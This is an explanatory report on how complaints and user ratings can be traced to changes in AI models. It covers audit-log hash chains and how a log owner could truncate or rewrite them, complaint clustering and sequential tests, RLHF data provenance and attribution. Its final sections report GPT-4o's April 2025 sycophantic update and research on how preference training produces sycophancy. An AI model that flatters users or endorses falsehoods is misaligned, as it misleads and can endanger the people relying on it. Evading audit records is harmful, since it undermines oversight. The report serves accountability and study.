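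Every link in the table points to something earlier. This is unavoidable in an append-only log, because nobody can go back to May's entry 1 and add that it led to version 8. PROV's links also point from later things to earlier ones, and a computer can easily search them in reverse. The Participation Ledger's sample entry for P12's prompt links forward to the test that the prompt influenced, so the maintainers would have to take the slightly awkward step of numbering the test before they entered the prompt.

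Even an unbroken path shows only that staff cited the letter as a reason. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### What a hash chain catches

According to entry 2, the income estimate "probably affects other seasonal workers". If one of those workers later sues the lender, the entry will be evidence that the lender knew of the problem in March. Someone may then want to change the wording, and an administrator of an ordinary database can do so in a minute.

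A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length, the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

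h_i = SHA-256(event_i, h_(i-1))

Here event_i is the content of entry i and h_i is its hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain needs a fixed starting value; Ojewale and colleagues use "GENESIS". To check the log, an auditor's program recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one.

If the administrator rewords entry 2, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored h_2. The administrator can replace h_2 with the new value, but h_3 was computed from the old one, so the mismatch moves to entry 3. Correcting h_3 moves it to entry 4. If the administrator deletes entry 2, entry 3 directly follows entry 1, and the check fails because h_3 was computed from h_2, not h_1.

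Nakrani ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, deleted, inserted or reordered log entries. The check detected the change every time, as the mathematics implies. Checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

However, checking a chain's hashes doesn't show whether entries are missing from the end. If the administrator deletes entries 7 and 8, the first six still match their hashes, because none of those hashes depends on later entries. Nakrani's trials presumably did not include deletions of only the last entry. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because someone who breaks into a system will want to delete the latest entries, which may record the break-in. Recomputing the chain would not alone reveal that the log had been truncated, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it would.

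Entries can also go missing by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether AI agents may carry out certain actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the system had already sent out, yet every chain still passed verification.

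The administrator could also reword entry 2 and then recompute every hash from h_2 to h_8. The formula is public and the lender has all the entries, so this takes a fraction of a second. The result is a valid chain with a false entry.

Both tricks fail if someone outside the lender has a copy of the latest hash. If the lender lodges h_8 with an outsider on 12 May, a log that ends at entry 6 will have no h_8 to match the copy, and a rewritten log will have a different one. The copy protects only the entries up to that point. If the lender last lodged a hash on 24 April, when the log ended at entry 5, it can still rewrite or remove the test result, the approval and the deployment without being detected. Lodging a hash every evening limits such tampering to one day's entries.

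The outsider has to be independent of the lender. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, other people still have to trust the organisation. Similarly, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the guarantees of Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, are of little use in a dispute with Amazon. Suitable outsiders include timestamping services, which certify that a file existed at a certain time, and transparency services, which keep registers of signed statements that others can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard design for transparency services. The lender could also print the latest hash in its replies to complainants, since it could not get all the copies back. The gardener could not read anyone else's complaint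 from the hash.

Ma and Tsudik prefer to protect the whole log with a running signature, made with secret keys that the logging machine erases after use. This protects an honest organisation against intruders, who cannot recover the old keys. It would not protect the gardener against the lender, because the lender could keep a copy of the keys.

None of these methods can reveal a complaint that the lender never entered, or an entry that was false when the lender made it. Mushkani also expects some maintainers to enter a change but cite only the contributions that suit them, and suggests that stewards co-sign changes. To find missing complaints, an auditor needs a second list to compare with the log. Shaw had one because the programs that asked for decisions kept their own records of the answers. Complainants, ombudsmen and advice charities hold the equivalent records for complaints, so an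 auditor can ask them for a sample of letters and look for each one in the log.

This comparison is more useful if the lender saves the entry before sending the gardener her complaint number. Shaw's system normally works in this order, and in 70 runs with crashes and other faults, covering 155,946 requests, it never sent a decision that was missing from the log. If the lender did the same, a complaint number without an entry would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. An entry would not prove that the reply arrived, however, since Shaw's log contained 287 decisions for which the requesting program never received an answer.

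### Complainants' privacy

A log that nobody can alter without detection makes it hard to remove complainants who want to be taken out. Two years later, the gardener may ask the lender to erase her letter, which describes her income and her business. Deleting entry 1 would make the check fail at entry 2, but keeping it would mean ignoring her request, which the law forbids in some places. Other complainants have more at stake. A welfare claimant may fear that caseworkers will hold a complaint against her, and Mushkani warns that organisations could use a ledger to track participants and punish dissent. The Participation Ledger has a status for withdrawn consent, but each organisation must decide what to do with the entries already in the log.

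The simplest precaution is to use the number C-0187 as a pseudonym and keep the gardener's name in a separate file. The lender can then erase her name by deleting her line in that file. But the entry may still identify her, since the lender cannot have refused many landscape gardeners a van loan in February. Without the separate file, an auditor also can't phone complainants to ask whether the log describes their complaints fairly, or tell whether forty complaints came from forty people or from one. Giving each person a single pseudonym for all their complaints would let the auditor count complainants, but it would also make them easier to recognise.

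The lender can also keep the letter outside the log and enter only its hash, as Nakrani proposes for confidential documents. As long as the letter exists, an auditor can compute its hash and confirm that it is the one the lender received. After the lender deletes it, the chain still passes the check, but the auditor knows only that there was a letter. No one can then judge whether the triage decision was a fair response to it unless the gardener has a copy. Her copy must be identical to the lender's file, and a new scan of the same page has a different hash, so the lender should send her the file itself.

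A hash can also reveal content that is easy to guess. If a form has only a few possible answers, anyone can hash each one and see which result matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the content.

Deleting a complaint letter is hard because backups may contain copies. A common solution is to encrypt each letter with its own key and destroy the key when the letter must be deleted, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, removes the encrypted content of old log entries but keeps the outcome of each decision. The log still passes the check for alterations because its hashes do not cover the encrypted text.

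This is as bad for the auditor as deleting the letter, and it gives the lender an easy way to get rid of an embarrassing complaint. The aiAuthZ design also logs each erasure, so an auditor who finds thirty erasures in the week before an audit can ask to see the requests behind them.

Erasure can also prevent anyone from reproducing a test's original figures exactly. If one of the 60 past borrowers in entry 6 has their data erased, the lender can rerun the test on only the other 59.

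Another option is to keep everything but restrict who sees what. The public might see only the number of complaints and their outcomes, while an auditor sees the entries without names. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging each inspection of the log, which would help protect complainants from curious staff. With restricted access, the auditor depends on the lender to choose what to show. The chain is also harder to check, because checking it requires the full content of every entry. The lender can avoid this by storing the sensitive parts elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the entries, but the auditor must then ask to see the hidden parts to confirm that they have not changed.

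The gardener should be able to see her own entry without reading anyone else's. The lender can arrange this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries in pairs until one remains. Shaw's system uses such trees alongside its chain. The gardener could compute the final hash from her entry and a few other hashes, then compare it with the one the lender had given to an outsider. She would then know that her complaint was in the log, but not whether the lender had acted on it.

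Storing less data protects people best and makes the log cheaper to keep. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that the logs, datasets and other files from a large project can run to terabytes. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 machine learning practitioners. One kept detailed records of which inputs had led to which predictions and used them to investigate odd results. Another worked with sensitive client data and was not allowed to store any of it, so the team relied on weaker signals, such as user feedback, to find out whether the model was working. For such a team, a complaint may be the only evidence of an error, and there will be no stored input to check it against.

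## How do many complaints lead to one change?

The gardener's letter was one complaint that led to one update, version 8 of the lender's model, but most organisations that receive many complaints will have more complicated records. An update may resolve hundreds of complaints at once, for example if the lender corrects an error in how it reads bank statements. Some complaints may need several updates, as the gardener's would if the model also lowered her score for months without income. And a single complaint may not justify any update, because every model makes some mistakes and correcting one may cause others.

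One report is enough to reveal some faults, such as a chatbot showing a customer somebody else's bank balance. Staff can identify other faults, such as a model refusing too many self-employed people, only by considering many complaints together. The record has to show how they did this.

### Reports about one system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, first published 2025, revised June 2026) proposes a general method in which people report their own experiences with one system. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. If the combined reports meet a certain condition, the administrator takes the corresponding action, such as returning to an earlier version of the model.

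The restriction to one system matters because public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems and contain little information about any one of them. A lender should set the condition before looking at the complaints. Otherwise, if it doesn't want to act, it can choose a threshold that the complaints don't reach.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had resulted from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) also collects individual reports, but its administrators look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. When they find one, they can investigate and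 warn the public. A complaints department that wants to improve a model needs to work more like VAERS.

The administrator can be the company that runs the system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity. The company can change the model, but it can ignore the results. An outsider can only apply pressure and may never learn whether it worked. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these regrets, especially among people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

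### Grouping complaints by what they say

An administrator can group reports by their content. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with doctors' comments on a scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Over 16 months, 470 doctors in a large American hospital system used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. Only 55 of them left written comments, for a total of 467 comments.

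The researchers used software that turns each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups comments with similar numbers. They removed 77 comments that did not concern safety and grouped the remaining 390 again. The largest group had 72 comments about medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering off a drug.

The next largest cluster had 67 comments about sleep medicine problems, such as missing phone numbers for sleep centres. Most seem to come from one sleep specialist who commented often. The specialist may well have been right every time, but the cluster isn't evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at other subjects. A rule for deciding when to act on comments should therefore count commenters as well as comments.

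Grouping can also lose complaints. In its first run, the software left 148 of the 467 comments outside every cluster. These clearly included reports of safety problems, so somebody has to read them. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct a mistake in the notes without reporting it, which leaves no comment to group. They therefore treat the comments as evidence that certain errors happen, not of how often.

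### Counting who complains

The lender can also count complaints by who sent them. Suppose 120 refused applicants complain in the six months after version 8 goes live, and 45 of them are self-employed. Self-employed people make up 20 per cent of applicants, so they would have sent about 24 of the complaints if they complained at the same rate as everyone else.

To find out whether this could be chance, treat each complaint as having an independent 20 per cent probability of coming from a self-employed applicant. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 24, is then

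√(120 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 4.4

The actual count is 21 above the expected 24, or 4.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a count this high less than once in 100,000 times. But this assumes that the complaints are independent. If one person sends ten letters, or a trade association gives its members a letter to sign, the count can differ much more from 24 by chance.

Even if chance can't explain the 45 complaints, the model may not be treating self-employed people any worse, because they may be more willing to complain. Suppose that 10,000 people applied, 2,000 of them self-employed, and that the lender wrongly refused 10 per cent of both groups. It would have wrongly refused 200 self-employed people and 800 others. If 45 of the 200 complained and 75 of the 800 did, the lender would receive these 120 complaints. It is just as possible for worse treatment to go unnoticed. If self-employed people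 were half as willing to complain as others, the lender could wrongly refuse them twice as often and receive no more than the expected share of complaints from them.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a formula that allows for this:

relative risk ≥ β / b

The relative risk is how often the lender wrongly refuses members of the group, compared with the average applicant. β is the factor by which the group is over-represented among the complaints, here 45/24, or 1.875. b is the largest factor by which the group's complaints per wrongful refusal could exceed the average. If b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.5, leaving chance aside. If b could be as high as 1.875, as in the example of the 200 and the 800, the lower limit falls to 1 and the complaints are no evidence of unequal treatment. The lender can't work out b from the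 complaints alone, so it has to assume a value or estimate it by checking refusals that nobody complained about.

### Checking every week

The standard deviation calculation is valid if the lender checks once, after 120 complaints. But a lender that wants to catch problems early will check every week, and each check could raise a false alarm. If the chance of that is 5 per cent at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is well above 5 per cent, and it approaches certainty if the lender keeps checking indefinitely. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the lender checks.

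One of the sequential tests that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new complaint will come from a self-employed applicant. Her money grows by 40 per cent when she is right and shrinks by 10 per cent when she is wrong. If self-employed applicants truly make 20 per cent of complaints, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. The lender can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. If it watches ten groups at once, it needs to wait for £200 to keep the overall chance at that level.

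After 45 wins and 75 losses, the gambler has 1.4⁴⁵ × 0.9⁷⁵, or about £1,390. If the complaints arrived at an even rate, she passed £200 at the 88th complaint, about seven weeks before the 120th. In the full test, she adjusts her stake after each complaint so that her money grows faster if the group really is over-represented.

The same complaints are much weaker evidence once the lender allows for some groups being more willing to complain than others. Suppose it wants to detect a relative risk above 1.2 and assumes that b is at most 1.25. Multiplying the two gives 1.5, so it has to test whether the group's share of complaints is above 30 per cent instead of 20. A fair game now pays the gambler 35 per cent for a win and costs her 15 per cent for a loss, and after the 120 complaints she has less than £4. At this rate, she would need about 480 complaints to reach £200.

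Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They went through the reports in order of arrival and compared 29 groups by age and sex. The betting test, set to detect groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after only 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Researchers later confirmed the risk to young men. However, Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, an administrator would have needed a hint from doctors' accounts of individual cases.

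Their other trial is closer to the lender's situation and less encouraging. They divided 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders into 115 groups and simulated who would complain. When people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group for being over-represented by a factor of 1.2, and over 16,000 for a factor of 1.8. When people with weak finances complained most, one of the faster tests was misleading. At a factor of 1.6, the groups it flagged first were on average only 5 per cent more likely than other applicants to be refused despite healthy finances.

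Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their tests allow. A lender with 120 complaints might sensibly investigate when the gambler passes £200 in the easier game. Staff can then recheck a sample of refusals, including those of people who did not complain, without waiting for hundreds more complaints.

### What to record about a cluster

Suppose the lender follows this rule. Its record might look like this:

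| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cluster | K-14: complaints from self-employed applicants whom the lender refused using version 8 |
| Members | 45 complaint numbers, from 45 people |
| Grouping | By employment status on the application form; two members of staff then read every letter and found that 31 were about months without income and 14 about money in business accounts |
| Rule | Adopted 1 May: investigate if the bet against a 20 per cent share passes £200 |
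| Result | Passed on 22 September, with 33 of 88 complaints; 45 of 120 by 10 November |
| Decision | 17 November, by the head of credit modelling: stop lowering scores for months without income; do not count money in business accounts as income |
| Reasons | Results of the rechecked refusals and of a comparison of past borrowers, both attached |

The date of the rule shows that the lender adopted it before the complaints arrived. The lender should also record the weeks when the result stayed below £200. Otherwise, if a year has no entries, an auditor can't tell whether the result stayed below £200 or nobody checked it.

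A cluster's list of members has to stay as it was on the day of the decision. If another self-employed applicant complains in December, that complaint can't have influenced a decision made in November, but the lender can add a new entry with a longer list. One complaint can belong to several clusters, and the lender should also keep a list of complaints that belong to none.

With such a record, an auditor can trace any of the 45 complaints to the cluster, then to the decision, and then to the next version of the model, so the lender doesn't need to link each complaint to the new version separately. But being in a cluster is weaker evidence that a complaint had influence than being cited in the decision. The entry records who read the letters because, if staff had only counted them, each complaint would have mattered only by adding one to the total.

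### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI has carried out a similar exercise in public. It publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to prompts on contentious subjects. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons, without reading the Spec.

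A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure measures agreement with the model's interpretation of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

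OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and selected those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but the human-led method wouldn't work for a million people because a researcher can't read that many responses.

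The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants could not see. Two second-hand summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on three outcomes. The last column compares them with the version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from 27 October:

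| Proposal | Outcome | Reason | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous | Contains the new wording almost verbatim |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still bars content designed to manipulate them |
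| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Needs more research and safeguards | Still restricts erotica to specific circumstances |

OpenAI probably adopted other changes too, since OwnYourAI calls the political one "one of the adopted changes", but they are hard to identify from OpenAI's announcements. In the 12 September 2025 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, the company credits the exercise with "several other improvements" to the Spec but does not list them. An outsider can trace the change on political content only because its wording is known. However, OpenAI published the participants' responses, so anyone can check how much support a proposal had.

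The adopted change was also modest. According to OwnYourAI, the old text already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new text makes this clearer. OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have loosened the rules substantially. It had a reasonable argument for caution, because someone who ranks four answers to one prompt isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a million personalised messages. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit such messages even if a person reviews them before sending. Still, the three known outcomes show only that the public could get a rule clarified.

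OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. This matters because a ranking can have many explanations. Someone who prefers a fiery political speech to a refusal may want fewer restrictions on politics, or may just dislike refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that it could only be sure by asking the participants.

Changing the Model Spec does not by itself change a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, and a model may apply what it has learned in unintended ways. A complete record would therefore need separate entries for the new wording, the first model trained on it, and a test of that model's behaviour.

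OpenAI does not appear to have published a second round. Its earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, but these came before the August 2025 exercise. In its release notes, OpenAI does not attribute the Spec updates of October 2025, December 2025 or August 2026 to a new round. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant, a model from March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on matters such as tone, but it does not specify which feedback.

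### Telling people what happened

Dai and colleagues suggest two ways to tell people the outcome: a public notice and direct contact with those who reported the problem. The lender should use both. A notice on its website can reach applicants who had the same problem and never complained, but a complainant can't tell from it whether the lender counted her letter or what the decision means for her own application.

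The lender should not send all 45 complainants the same reply. It can tell the 31 who wrote about months without income that their complaint was one of 45 from self-employed applicants, and that it has decided to stop lowering scores for such months. It should also tell them when it expects to deploy the new version and whether it will reassess their applications. It should not tell each of them that their letter changed the model, because it doesn't know whether it would have decided differently with 44 complaints.

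The lender should refuse the other 14 by letter and explain why. It could say that it compared 400 past borrowers who had money in a business account with 400 who had similar personal incomes but no such money. In the first group 26 had defaulted, and in the second 25, so the extra money did not seem to make repayment more likely. The letter should also say how to challenge the decision and what evidence would make the lender reconsider. If the lender has only postponed a decision, it should give a date for the next review, because otherwise it can go on answering that it needs more research for years.

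The lender can send the same explanation to people who complain about business accounts after November, but only after somebody has checked whether their letters contain anything new. If a cluster of complaints is very small, the lender may need to leave out details that would identify the other complainants. When an anonymous report arrives, the lender can issue a number and later publish the outcome under it.

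The lender should log each reply and any response to it, and reopen the decision if several of the 14 write back to say that staff misread their letters or put them in the wrong group.

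## Can feedback be traced once a model has been trained on it?

In the cases so far, somebody has read each complaint or cluster of complaints and decided what to do. Developers can also train a model directly on people's ratings, and then perhaps nobody reads any particular one. Suppose the lender runs a chatbot, and the gardener asks it whether the lender will count her summer earnings. The chatbot warmly tells her yes. By now she knows that this is wrong, so she clicks the thumbs-down button. Three months later, the lender releases a new version of the chatbot, trained partly on such clicks.

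With good records, the lender can show that her click was in the training data, but it is much harder to show that the click changed how the chatbot behaves.

### From the click to the new model

A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, involves training two models. Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. They then train the main model to write answers that get high scores. The gardener's click might go through these steps:

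| Step | What happens | What identifies the click | How the link gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The software saves the click with the conversation | A message number, an account and a time | Staff export only the text and the rating for training |
| Filtering | A program drops spam and private details | The message number | Nobody keeps a list of what the program dropped, or why |
| Removal of duplicates | The program keeps one of 30 near-identical items | The number of the surviving item | The other 29 numbers disappear |
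| Weighting | The developer makes rare kinds of feedback count for more | The message number and its weight | The weight appears only in the training code |
| Pairing | The developer adds a second answer and labels it as better | The number of the pair | The pair has no reference to the click |
| Training the reward model | The program fits the model to all the pairs at once | The version of the dataset | The record of the training run does not name the version |
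| Training the main model | The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them | The version of the reward model | The record of the run names only "the latest" reward model |

Pairing is necessary because many reward models learn from comparisons. The click shows only that the gardener disliked one answer, so the lender might get another model to write a second. She never saw that answer and might have disliked it too. The reward model, r, then learns to give the better answer of each pair a higher score. The usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

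P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A leads by 2, it is 88 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly different process at Meta, where users could mark a chatbot's answer with a heart. Answers did not need to be paired for training. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 if the answer had received a heart or a 0 if not. But an answer with a thumbs-down would presumably also get a 0, just like an answer that nobody had rated, so the reward model could not distinguish a thumbs-down from no rating.

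Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share to one in ten in a dataset of a million examples, which made each heart count about 111 times as much relative to the other messages. To train the main model, they had it write four new answers to each prompt and learn from the one the reward model scored highest, so a particular heart could affect the main model only through the reward model.

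Datasets that developers share with researchers often lack the information needed to trace a rating. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), these datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the preference, often with a time, but do not reliably identify the rater. They rarely show how long the rater had been working or what else they had seen that day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress changes what raters prefer, but without such details nobody can check this in existing data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports are also often incomplete, giving only partial reasons, or none, for how developers selected raters and combined their judgments.

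### How to keep the link

The lender can give the click a permanent number, F-5521, and copy that number into every file derived from the click. The training program can ignore the number. For each version of a dataset, the lender should also keep a list of the included clicks, their weights, and any merged duplicates, and a second list of the excluded clicks and the reasons for leaving them out.

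The record of each training run then has to list the versions it used. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording how the developer obtained the feedback, which preference datasets and reward models came from it, and which training runs used them. An auditor could then trace F-5521 through preference dataset 12 and reward model 4 to version 9 of the chatbot.

This path can still miss some of the click's influence, because developers also use ratings to choose which model to release. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot with their reward model, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so they suggest using the scores to block releases that users would like less. A click could therefore affect which chatbot people get even if the lender never trained that chatbot on it. When the lender approves a version,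 it should record any reward model it used to judge that version.

### Did the click change the chatbot?

The most direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one item and comparing the results. Let f be a measurement of the chatbot's behaviour, such as the probability that it promises to count summer earnings. Then:

effect of item i = f(model trained on everything) − f(model trained on everything except i)

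Repeating the training to test each rating would take far too much computing time. One round of reinforcement learning at Meta took 256 specialised chips one to two days, so testing 1,000 heart reactions one at a time would occupy those chips for three to five years.

Chance also affects the result, because training usually starts from random values or takes the data in random order. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In three runs with the same settings but different random choices, the model did so on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. Differences this large would hide the effect of one click. To detect it, the lender would have to average over many runs or make the same random choices each time.

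Leaving out one item can also mislead when many people give similar feedback. If 30 people object to the same false promise, removing any one of their clicks may change nothing, even though the 30 together changed the chatbot. The lender would need to leave out all 30 at once to see their effect.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of item i on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

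θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model fits item i, and its gradient, ∇ℓᵢ, shows how that loss changes as each parameter changes. ∇f shows the same for the chatbot's behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the data curves, which is roughly how strongly the data constrain each parameter. The formula gives the rate at which f would change if item i counted for slightly more. Dividing by the number of items gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

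For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the gradients are 0.5 for f and −2 for ℓᵢ, and H is 4. The influence is −0.5 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.25. With 1,000 items in the dataset, item i raised f by about 0.00025.

The formula assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape with the trained model at the bottom, which is not true of large language models. H would also have billions of rows for such a model, so researchers have to approximate it.

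### How well attribution works

Training data attribution is the task of finding which training data caused a model's behaviour. The best results are for large groups of items. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) kept the random choices in training fixed and computed each item's influence exactly by following its effect through every training step. When they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that explaining each behaviour this way takes about as much computation as training the model.

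The effect of a single item is harder to trace. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a less compute-intensive approximation to predict the effect of removing one item from a set of 1,024. On a small model from 2019, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.40 with the effects measured by retraining. The paper also applies the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. Once an index of about 1.4 terabytes was built, finding the most influential examples for 1,000 answers took 14 minutes. Checking these results by repeated retraining would have taken too much computation.

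The methods are also less accurate when many documents teach the same thing, which is a problem for an organisation that receives many similar complaints. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a well-known method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when 50 did. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Yu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing how the methods measured gradients and by counting only the highest-scoring words in each document.

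In reinforcement learning, Nautiyal found that attribution could identify the training steps that had changed the model, but could not reliably identify the answers from which it had learned "QZXBT". Ranking the steps by gradient size, without considering the behaviour, worked about as well. In a closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had earned a bonus for "QZXBT", and the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect. This is one researcher's work on an artificial behaviour in a small model, but attribution would probably be even harder for a behaviour that nobody had planted.

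The lender could still use attribution to decide which ratings to reread. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 human preferences and reversed about 4 per cent of them to favour flattery. When they ranked the preferences by their influence on a reward model, a reversed one came above an untouched one 71 per cent of the time. They also ranked the original preferences to find raters who favoured long answers. People who checked the 100 most suspect preferences judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method needs a small set of trustworthy preferences for comparison, and it worked less well when these came from a different dataset. It also measures influence only on the reward model, not on a chatbot later trained with it.

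### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. As Dai and colleagues recount, people complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

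OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

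Some expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to release the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

Users' approval thus influenced the update twice, first as a training signal and then as a reason to release the model. OpenAI's user trials relied partly on ratings, which were unlikely to reveal a fault caused by training for good ratings. The testers' doubts were better evidence because they did not depend on users' approval.

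OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an attempt to retrain the model without the ratings signal, which would have been the leave-one-out test for this case. The public therefore knows that ratings went into the update and that the update was sycophantic, but the claim that the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is OpenAI's judgment.

Later research on open models gives that judgment mixed support. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. It gave up correct answers under pressure from a user 12 per cent of the time before training on preferences and 32 per cent afterwards. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same model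 with other questions and found a rise only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Across three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons. Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate sample answers.

Differences between the tests probably explain some of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections. Neither group studied ratings from a live product. About half of OLMo's preference data were pairs in which the developers simply labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's. These results therefore can't show what happened to GPT-4o.

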